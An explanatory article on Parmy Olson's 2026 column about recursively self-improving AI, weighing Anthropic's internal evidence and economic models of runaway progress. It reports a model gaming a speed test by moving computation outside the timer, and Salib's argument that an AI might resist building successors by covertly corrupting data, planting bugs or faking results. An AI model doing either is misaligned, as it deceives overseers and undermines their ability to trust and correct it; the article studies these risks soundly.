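# Parmy Olson's July 2026 column on self-improving AI, and the evidence for its claims

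## What Parmy Olson argued, and how her column is known

In a Bloomberg opinion column on 21 July 2026, Parmy Olson argued that recursively self-improving artificial intelligence (AI) is the field's next big step, that leading companies are putting large resources into it, and that there is no clear way to switch the development off. Such a system designs and builds a more capable successor, which then does the same. In its full form, the process needs no human involvement. Technology researchers long regarded this as a distant ambition, but Huamani and Ortutay reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that by September 2026 developers were describing it as near.

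Olson is a technology columnist at Bloomberg Opinion. According to a biographical note at the bookseller Schweitzer Online, she has written about AI since 2016, when she covered Silicon Valley for Forbes, and later reported for The Wall Street Journal. Her book *Supremacy*, about the rivalry between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, won the Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year award (Roush, *Bloomberg's Olson wins FT's Business Book of the Year*, 2024).

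Her column came nearly seven weeks after *When AI builds itself*, an essay published on 4 June 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of AI models. Marina Favaro, who leads the company's in-house Anthropic Institute, and Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, wrote the essay, using internal data to argue that AI is already speeding up AI development. On 23 July, two days after Olson's column, Pontus Staunstrup summarised it for the Swedish business outlet Dagens PS in *Nu förbättrar AI sig själv* ("Now AI is improving itself"). Olson's claims here are translated from that summary (Staunstrup, 2026), which is good enough for the outline of her argument but not for judging her exact wording.

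### The terms in the argument

AI models are programs whose abilities come mostly from training on very large amounts of data. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train models, run them and test research ideas. Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train models at or near the most capable level.

Anthropic describes two broad kinds of work in building a frontier model. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose which ideas to try next. Automated AI research means that AI systems do this work, with or without people setting the direction. Automation is a matter of degree, and a company can automate much of the work while people still choose the goals.

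AI agents made this practical. An agent is a model that takes many steps on its own towards a goal, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. A chatbot can suggest a fix for a failing program, but someone has to copy it across and try it. An agent edits the files itself, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. Anthropic describes a roughly similar progression among its own employees, who pasted short snippets from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, then worked with agents that could edit entire files, and now use agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The last stage on the company's timeline, dated "20XX?", is called "Closing the loop", in which agents build and train models themselves.

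The word "self" in "self-improvement" is used loosely. One model does the work that produces the next, so "lineage" would be more exact. The definition does not require a running model to rewrite itself. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) criticizes the word, asking what precisely the "self" is. He considers the whole concept speculative and links the term's current use to AI systems' growing ability to write code without human supervision.

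Journalists have also used the phrase for a different technology. In January 2026 Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) applied it to models that keep learning after their developers finish training them. Hassabis told Axios that Google was exploring whether models could go on learning "out in the wild". Learning new skills from users is different from designing a successor, though the two could be combined. The column uses the term as Staunstrup defines it, for AI that automates its own research, writes and improves its own code, and proposes new experiments.

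High expectations for such a loop go back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

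Good assumed a machine that already surpasses people at everything intellectual. The present debate is about whether the loop can start with partial automation, using systems that do some of the work of AI development very well and some of it badly. The meaning of "intelligence explosion" has shifted too. Jeong (2026) reported in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, an article for the South Korean outlet iNews24, that in September 2026 a group of 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Clark of Anthropic, used the term for the compression of years of technical progress into months. That could happen with machines far less capable than the ultraintelligent one Good described.

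### What Olson claimed

In Staunstrup's account, Olson starts from the claim that the next big step in AI is AI that can improve itself, rather than smarter chatbots or more AI agents. The idea was not new in July, since Axios had put "next big thing" in a headline six months earlier, though about a somewhat different technique. AI systems now do research through agents, so "more agents" and "self-improvement" are hardly rival directions. The claim makes most sense as one about purpose, meaning that the coming systems' work on their own successors will matter most, ahead of their usefulness to customers.

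Olson also argues that self-improvement has moved from science fiction to a stated aim of several of the world's largest AI companies. The following month, a Time article, *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026), similarly described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research. Anthropic's own language is more reserved than "aim" suggests. Favaro and Clark describe full recursive self-improvement as where a trend leads if it continues, and call it "not inevitable", although their essay's subtitle, "Our progress toward recursive self-improvement", makes it sound like a goal. The company openly delegates a growing share of AI development to AI. Whether that counts as pursuing recursive self-improvement depends on how much of the process a company must intend to hand over for the term to apply.

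In the Swedish account, Staunstrup wrote that Olson describes how leading laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic are now putting "large resources" into recursive self-improvement, but he gave no sum. He credited the description to Olson but linked it to a page on another website, Machine Brief, and put the Bloomberg link on the words that introduce her. The sum would be hard to estimate, because a developer can use the same compute and coding agents to build this year's product and to automate next year's research.

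Olson also questions the argument that development has to continue quickly because "less cautious actors" would otherwise get there first. The phrase resembles one in the Anthropic essay, where Favaro and Clark wrote that slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively, but that a slowdown which merely "lets the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe. Olson had covered this kind of reasoning in her earlier book *Supremacy*. According to Publishers Weekly's review, the book recounts how Altman came to believe that it was in humanity's interest for OpenAI to create the technology as soon as possible, which led him to abandon the organisation's nonprofit status for a partnership with Microsoft.

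The most striking line in Dagens PS comes from Olson's claim that there is no clear button to turn the development off. The Swedish word is *utvecklingen*, which can mean technical development or the course of events. In either sense, it refers to something larger than one machine. An off switch could mean a way to halt a single system, one company's programme, or every developer at once, and these differ enormously in difficulty. Olson's claim is most plausible when it concerns every developer, because a company can shut down its own servers but nobody can shut down those of all its competitors.

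Anthropic had conceded something similar in June. Favaro and Clark wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, which implies that it cannot yet do so reliably. In a CNN report, *Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to improve itself*, Isidore described their essay as a warning that the industry needs a "brake pedal" or risks losing control of what it has made. Olson's point about the switch is therefore mostly a blunter version of the company's own position. Any dispute is about what a company should do in the meantime.

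When Olson won her prize in December 2024, the Financial Times' *Winner Parmy Olson on AI* (2024) quoted her in its headline as saying "It's not uncontrollable" and noted that she stressed oversight of new technology. On this evidence, it would be a mistake to read the column as fatalistic. She could believe AI is controllable and still think, a year and a half later, that nobody has built the controls.

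### What Dagens PS appears to have added

Staunstrup added facts to these claims that he did not credit to Olson. He cited a $650 million funding round for Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that wants to build an AI that improves itself in an accelerating loop. He cited Anthropic's essay for the figure that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. He repeated a January forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI might handle most or nearly all of software development within six to twelve months. He also reported that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, because Claude produces code faster than people can check it.

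Olson may have used some of the same material, since the Anthropic essay was available to anyone writing on the subject in July 2026. But Staunstrup names Anthropic as his source for the code figure and the bottleneck, and for the funding round he links to a report in the technology outlet The Decoder. It is safest to treat these points as his own additions and not to judge Olson's argument by them.

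Because the text of the essay is public, the passages that Staunstrup drew from it also give some idea of how closely he follows a source. His code figure is accurate, but he goes a little further than Anthropic did on code review. He called human checking "the limiting factor" in development work, while Favaro and Clark wrote that code review "has become a new bottleneck" and mentioned a second one, that employees working with the models generate far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. Summaries often make a source's claims slightly stronger in this way, which is a reason to be careful with the most dramatic sentence in his article.

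### Whether self-improvement without people has begun

That sentence is in the opening paragraph, where Staunstrup wrote that AI which can improve itself "without human involvement" is already under way on a large scale. It directly follows a sentence he credits to Olson but has no attribution of its own, so it could be her view or his paraphrase of the general situation. It contradicts the essay he cites a few paragraphs later, in which Anthropic defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and wrote, "We are not there yet."

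The two statements are about seven weeks apart, and no development in between would explain the difference. Most of the conflict comes from the words "without human involvement". Without that phrase, Staunstrup's own definition (AI that automates research, writes code and proposes experiments) describes things that Anthropic says its models already do. The phrase also contradicts his own article, which reports that engineers now spend their time directing, reviewing and deciding what to build. If human review limits the pace of the work, humans are still involved in it. Favaro and Clark locate the remaining gap in judgement, above all in choosing goals, where they say Claude still falls well short of people.

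Later reporting supports the essay on this point. In September, Scribner (2026) reported in the Axios explainer *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that an OpenAI employee said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models. That is substantial progress towards the loop, but the AI systems were running experiments "as directed by humans". The same month, Huamani and Ortutay found for the Associated Press that Claude worked under human supervision even when it completed most of a research task from a single high-level prompt, and that the models were not yet completely autonomous.

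Favaro and Clark did not predict the full form, and thought the evidence pointed towards a future in which people still set the research directions. They did warn that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", but even that warning left some critics unpersuaded, according to the headline of Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Another Scientific American article, *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, says that leading models can already write and refine their own software, and that the open question is whether this can ever snowball. On 27 November, four months after Olson's column, Donevan, Detrow and Yu (2026) still placed the full form in the future in *What happens when AI models can improve themselves?*, a segment for the American broadcaster NPR, though they thought the leading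 laboratories "may be shockingly close".

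## How AI could improve AI, and what would limit the speed

Developers improve AI models by repeating a research cycle. They choose a problem, propose an experiment, write the code, run it on the compute they can spare and judge the result. Eventually they train a new model that combines the changes that worked. AI agents now do a lot of the work at some steps and little at others.

### One turn of the loop

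People still choose which problems an AI developer works on, such as how to get its next model to learn programming with less compute. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude is worse than people at making these choices.

The next step is to propose an experiment, such as training two small models on the same data in different orders and comparing them. Agents can now do this as well as people in some settings. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open question in AI safety. People picked the question and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. Evidence on the quality of such ideas is mixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Si and colleagues in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, and another by Trehan and Chopra that found weaknesses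 in both research taste and execution.

Writing the code is the most automated step, and engineers now mainly direct and review it.

Running an experiment takes compute, and programming faster does not create more of it. An agent can start a training job, watch for errors and restart it after a crash, but the company still has to divide a limited stock of chips among projects. Experiments use most of that stock. Josh You of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Agents also need chips to run on, so adding agents can leave less compute for the experiments they propose.

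Results are easy to judge when a single number measures success. For example, if the aim is to make training code run faster without changing its output, an agent can time each version and keep the fastest. Claude is now far better at this than skilled researchers. But once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can measure, improvement slows or stalls, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), which describes a new method meant to avoid this problem.

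People also still decide which results to trust, and the volume of work makes that harder. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) estimated that 10,000 agents would produce about a trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day. A thousand people reading full time would read about 100 million words a day, so other AI systems would have to do nearly all the checking. Anthropic already has Claude automatically review proposed changes to its code.

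Finally, the developer trains the new model. OpenAI has largely automated this for experimental models, under human direction. But a full-scale model can take months to train, and a change that helped a small model may not help a large one. For instance, the result from Anthropic's April project did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

### What separates self-improvement from more agents

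Agents carry out nearly every automated step in the loop, so self-improvement differs from the "more AI agents" of Olson's contrast in whether the agents' output is used to improve the model. An agent that books flights leaves the underlying model unchanged, while one that finds a cheaper way to train the model helps produce a better one, which may then be better at finding such savings.

This kind of feedback is the only element that all definitions of recursive self-improvement share, according to a note by two researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Some people apply the term to any feedback, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for a process that runs without people. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found similarly inconsistent usage.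 They sorted the systems by what each one improves and how much people remain involved.

Even agents that only serve customers help a little to improve AI, because the revenue they bring in pays for compute for the next model. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their fuller models, though they expect it to work more slowly than AI doing the research directly. Olson's contrast is therefore one of degree, based on how much the agents' work improves the next model's capability.

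Current AI systems have no special insight into their own workings, as Lermen points out in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*. A model working on its successor has to run experiments, much as a human researcher does, and it faces the same obstacles.

### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one part of a process speeds up the whole only as far as the remaining parts allow. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic sees it at work in its own code-review bottleneck. If p is the share of the original work that gets faster, and s is the factor by which it does, then:

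speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, so that p = 0.8 and s = 10. That work now takes 8% of the original total time, and the other 20% is unchanged. The whole job takes 28% of the original time, so it is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the remaining 20% would limit the speed-up to 5. Extending AI to more of the work soon helps far more than making it faster at what it already does, because the limit rises to 20 at p = 0.95 and disappears at p = 1.

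Anthropic's 80% figure for code written by Claude can't be used as p in this formula, because p is a share of a project's total time, which includes choosing the question, waiting for training runs and working out what the results mean. If writing code took up half of a project and AI handled 80% of that half, p would be 0.4. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would be only about 1.7 times faster.

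The formula can also understate the benefit because it is based on people doing the same work as before. When code takes almost no effort to produce, researchers try things they would otherwise have skipped, and Anthropic reports that its employees do this.

### When faster research compounds

Amdahl's law gives the size of a single speed-up. It leaves open whether better AI makes the next improvement come sooner, and the one after that sooner still. To study this, economists borrow a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth:

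dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is software efficiency, or how much a developer gets out of a given amount of compute, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is research effort. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort speeds up improvement, and it falls below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is positive, each further percentage gain in efficiency takes more effort than the last.

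If AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much AI research, so E is proportional to A. The equation then makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research, roughly the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1 and slows if r is less than 1.

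Small differences around that threshold have large effects. With λ = 1, a β of 0.8 gives an r of 1.25, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 13% less time than the one before. A β of 1.25 gives an r of 0.8, and each doubling takes about 19% longer. If the first doubling took a year, ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold improvement) would take just under six years in the accelerating case, ten years at a steady pace, and almost 25 years in the slowing case. In the accelerating case, the equation reaches infinite efficiency in less than eight years. No real technology could do that, so the model must break down before then.

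Lermen uses a simpler equation, in which capability improves in proportion to its current level, and says the resulting exponential growth follows from "conservative assumptions". In Jones's terms, however, this amounts to assuming that r is exactly 1, and most of the dispute is about whether r is that high. Lermen acknowledges that his equation leaves out bottlenecks such as slow experiments and finite data.

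One step in Good's argument for an intelligence explosion also fails below this threshold, because when r is less than 1, even fully automated research slows down. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a "reproduction number", which compares the research productivity each improvement adds with the growing difficulty of the next one. Self-amplification begins when the added productivity outweighs the added difficulty, whatever the system's level of intelligence, so it could begin while people are still doing part of the work.

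### Estimates of r

The best data on software research come from chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses data from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes and estimate how much playing strength each update adds. Comparing the number of tests with the gains in efficiency gave an r of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This estimate is just below the threshold of 1, but it is uncertain enough that the true value could be above it.

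Epoch AI also estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The median estimate was above 1 in all four, but the difference was never statistically significant, and each estimate uses a single average growth rate. Its median estimate for the whole United States economy was about 0.25. Research seems to be unusually productive in software, which is why the possibility of a runaway deserves attention.

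Eth and Davidson (2025) were more confident. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, they compared the pace of AI software progress with growth in the number of researchers needed to sustain it. They concluded that progress had probably been faster, which implies an r above 1. If so, they argued, the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, even with a fixed amount of compute.

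The data behind all such estimates are poor. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found central estimates of r above 1 for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the ranges were too wide to settle the matter. Measuring research effort by counting papers in one field also misses ideas borrowed from others, such as the residual connections in language models, which owe much to work in computer vision. When Ho and Whitfill instead measured effort by OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers, they found that software efficiency had grown about as fast as the inputs, which puts r slightly below 1.

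They also doubt that the model can support predictions about an intelligence explosion. Jones designed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply research effort many times over within a few years, and nobody has observed research under those conditions. The model also has no limit on how much work can happen in parallel, so suddenly adding many AI researchers would produce almost instant progress in the equation. In reality, they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

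Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out whether research had already crossed the threshold. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to the index. With r at about 1, the loop sustains its own acceleration only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, an increase of 15% per point.

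To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues took the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's researchers reported in a survey and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% per point. The true average was probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and their labour is only one input to research. But an average can hide a recent rise. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, each would have been worth 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of each point is increasing, and METR concluded in a note on their work that "we cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

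### The compute bottleneck

The simple growth model includes only the thinking that goes into research. Epoch AI warned that if progress also needs experiments, and better software does not greatly reduce the resources they require, the model overstates the case for acceleration. Researchers at Forethought take the possibility of an explosion seriously, but their paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists this among the strongest objections to it.

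How much a limited supply of chips matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. A million AI researchers might choose their tests so well that they need fewer of them, or they might spend most of their time waiting for chips. If progress strictly requires more experimental compute, a fixed supply of chips stops the acceleration no matter how high r is. Ho and Whitfill also worked out a milder case, in which extra thinking still helps but compute accounts for two thirds of the effect of research inputs. This cuts r to a third of its original value, so r would have to start above 3 for progress to accelerate, and none of their central estimates was that high.

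That calculation depends heavily on the assumed trade-off, which researchers have not been able to measure reliably. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it using 2014 to 2024 data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Both later worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the 2025 findings inconclusive.

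Eth and Davidson replied that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips could run more tests over time. Cunningham and colleagues counter by citing work by Gundlach and colleagues, which shows that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs. If developers stopped adding compute, such improvements would eventually stop producing gains. Researchers may have found improvements of this sort because they expected ever larger computers, and might have looked for different ones if chips had been scarce.

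Compute is also not fixed in practice. Lermen cites estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, while the compute needed to reach a given level of language performance halves about every eight months. Together, these trends double effective compute in less than four months. The model with fixed chips is a test of whether software improvements alone could cause runaway progress, and progress can be very fast even if they could not.

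### Research taste and lossy self-improvement

Research taste, like chips, may be in short supply. It is the judgement to choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic concedes that scaling up compute and data may not produce it, and that getting past this obstacle could take a new idea as important as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's leading models.

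In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert (2026), an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, identifies three assumptions behind runaway self-improvement: the loop is closed, each round brings bigger gains than the last, and the loop keeps running without losing efficiency. He thinks all three fail because of friction, even as models become central to AI development. He argues that as developers add agents and compute to a problem, they get more loss and repetition.

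Lambert's best example is that agents can already lower a model's test loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, but a lower loss does not always make the model more useful. A model that gets better at some tasks also does not necessarily get better at designing experiments. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which requires watching many measures at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves, is in the last 1 to 3% of performance.

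Cunningham and colleagues describe how such losses could cut an acceleration short. If a training system has two parts and AI can improve only one, progress is fast until the other part uses most of the resources, then stalls. Some parts also have little room for improvement, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

Lambert's appeal to history is less convincing. He quotes an argument that science has a "complexity brake", based on patents per thousand people having peaked in the second half of the nineteenth century. But patent counts depend on law and business practice as well as inventiveness, and they are weak evidence about software. Whether progress looks "more linear than exponential", as he forecasts, also depends on what one plots. In Jones's model with λ = 1, r would have to be as low as 0.5 for software efficiency to follow a straight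 line. On the Epoch index, however, exponential growth in efficiency already appears as a straight line.

Anthropic responds to the point about taste by arguing that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. Ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that kind of work. Even if Claude never acquired taste, people could do the small fraction of the work that sets direction and leave the rest to agents. Anthropic adds that models might eventually learn taste, as they learned to explain jokes.

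The reply is persuasive about how much of the work AI can take over, but less so about the consequences. Anthropic says that even this cautious reading implies "compounding acceleration". But by Amdahl's law, if people kept 5% of the work and did it no faster than now, research could speed up at most twentyfold, and each improvement in the agents would add less as that limit approached. That would still be an enormous speed-up, but for acceleration to keep compounding, AI would have to take over the remaining work too, or people would have to get much faster at it. Incremental work also needs compute for its experiments.

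### Whether an AI would build its successor

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that even a system able to improve itself might have good reason to refuse. He starts from the standard argument that AI endangers people because a more capable system may pursue goals that conflict with theirs, and nobody knows how to prevent this reliably. He then applies the argument to an AI considering whether to build a more capable successor, which could threaten that AI's goals and even its existence.

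Trying to give the successor the same goals would not solve the problem, because training does not reliably produce the goal a designer specifies. Salib imagines an AI that was rewarded for producing paper clips but that came to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same reward, and the successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor is better at making paper clips, but it competes with the old AI for metal. An AI that foresaw this would be better off not building the successor.

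Whether an AI would foresee the danger depends on which abilities AI gains first. Salib thinks recognising the danger is easiest, which most people can do, improving AI is harder, and aligning the improved AI with the improver's own goals is hardest. If so, systems of roughly human ability would understand the risk before they could remove it, and progress would level off there until they could. He adds that such systems might coordinate better than competing companies, since there would be few of them and they might be able to inspect one another's code.

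The weakest premise is that the AI gets to decide. Salib predicts a plateau "at least if the AIs have any say", and he excludes narrow tools that people use to improve AI but that have no model of their own goals. At present, developers choose the goal, pay for the compute and decide whether to train the next model. An agent that declined to help would look like a faulty product, and its developer would probably retrain it or use another. The argument also depends on the system having stable goals of its own beyond its current task, and an agent that tunes training code for a few hours may have none. A system that had such goals and objected might resist covertly. Salib suggests it could corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code or produce false results that lead them into dead ends.

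## The evidence in Anthropic's essay

Measurements can partly show how close AI is to building its own successor. In *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark start with public benchmarks, then turn to data from inside Anthropic.

The benchmark that Favaro and Clark rely on most measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete about half the time, based on how long the tasks take a person. Claude Opus 3 could complete four-minute tasks in March 2024. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve hours. According to Favaro and Clark, the doubling time for task length has fallen from seven months to about four, and if that continues, models could take on tasks lasting weeks in 2027. Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from general release. METR, which runs the benchmark,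 could only set a lower limit of 16 hours for that model, because measuring further would have required new tasks.

Scores on two other benchmarks rose just as steeply. On SWE-bench, a model has to fix a program using a real bug report, and models went from a few per cent to nearly full marks in two years. On CORE-Bench, a model has to reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data, and scores rose from about 20% to nearly full marks in fifteen months. Rerunning someone else's study is much easier than designing one. Favaro and Clark also accept that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development.

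### Code and productivity

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic merged into its shared codebase before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026, Claude's share was above 80%. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only lines merged into production. Favaro and Clark think the 80% figure may be too low, because the company's tracking misses some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. The share is not unusual for a frontier developer. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar figure in April, according to *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI.

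Each engineer also merges about eight times as much code as before, though the stated baselines differ. In their introduction, Favaro and Clark compare 2026 with 2021–2025. In the main text, they compare the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. DeepLearning.AI's article uses the first quarter of 2023 as the baseline. The choice matters little if the baseline ends before 2025, because lines per engineer were flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to climb in 2025, so including that year would raise the average and make the multiple smaller. The most natural reading is that output per engineer in 2026 was about eight times its level before 2025.

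Lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and Favaro and Clark call the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". They point out that Anthropic doesn't reward people for writing more lines, which removes one reason to pad the count. But an agent may write a long program where an experienced engineer would write a short one.

A footnote in Favaro and Clark's essay gives another reason for caution. Users of GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, made about a billion commits (saved changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 they were making 275 million a week, or roughly 14 billion a year. The essay cites this growth to show how much the extra code strains shared infrastructure. But the growth also shows that code output has multiplied well outside the AI companies, so a surge at Anthropic is by itself weak evidence about the speed of AI research.

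To estimate productivity more directly, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026 how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Favaro and Clark expect the true figure to be somewhat lower, because respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. They still consider the overall claim plausible.

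"Four times" can mean several things, as Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* pointed out after Anthropic first published the figure in April. It could mean that AI is worth as much as having every employee do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This is a much weaker claim, because people choose different work when AI makes some of it take less effort. Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that the gain in the stronger sense was about 1.55 times. It also complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the survey. Anthropic later added details in the documentation for Claude Opus 4.7.

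Surveys outside Anthropic show a similar gap between speed and usefulness. METR (2026) found that people reported a median threefold gain in speed from AI tools, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. For example, a researcher can now build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the time it used to take, but the project may not really need one.

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code succeeds when employees use it. A language model sorts the tasks by difficulty, and a Claude model counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at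 a time until it found the debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours, while the same work would normally take two to three days.

Favaro and Clark warn that changes in workload can move these rates in the short term. Corrections are also an imperfect sign of failure, because users only correct the errors they notice. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks, describes a user who asked for a technical tutorial and caught four factual errors in it. The user asked twice for fact-checking and still found mistakes afterwards, which a less careful user might have missed.

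The evidence on code quality is weaker. Many employees think that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and is now about as good, but Favaro and Clark acknowledge that not everyone agrees. Anthropic also estimated that if its automated reviewer had read every past change to the codebase, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. Favaro and Clark do not say how many false alarms it would have raised.

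In April 2026 Claude also made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Favaro and Clark give this as an example of work that wouldn't otherwise have been done. Four years of labour is a poor measure of its value if nobody thought it was worth even a few months of someone's time.

### Experiments with a fixed score

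Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible. Each new version has to pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. According to Anthropic's system card, Opus 4.5 later made it 16.5 times faster and Opus 4.6 made it 34 times faster. In April 2026, Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times faster.

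The size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the original program leaves. In a footnote, Favaro and Clark warn against reading the speed-up as a real-world gain in training speed, since a company that has already tuned its training code could not make it 52 times faster. They think it is more informative to compare models with each other and with a person on the same task. But the human figure is only a rough guide, because it describes what one person achieves in a working day rather than what a team could achieve in a month.

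Models can also cheat on this test. In some attempts, Mythos Preview moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program, so the timer measured almost nothing. Anthropic excluded attempts that failed validation, and people checked the best-scoring ones by hand. The company now concludes little from high scores on this and similar tests. It designed them to rule out dangerous abilities, reasoning that a model that failed them could not automate much research. Recent models pass nearly all of them, so the tests no longer show whether these models have such abilities.

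The AI safety project from April covered more of the research process. It tested whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. The score is 0% if the strong model ends up no better than the weak one, and 100% if it does as well as it would have after training on correct answers.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings on a forum and sending results to a server for scoring, and reached 97%. The nine agents used 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. Two people working ordinary days for a week put in little more than 100 hours, so the agents had several times as long and could also build on the researchers' code. But the agents'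 time cost only about $22 an hour, which is a large part of their appeal.

Favaro and Clark write that the only meaningful role people played was setting the direction. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the researchers had.

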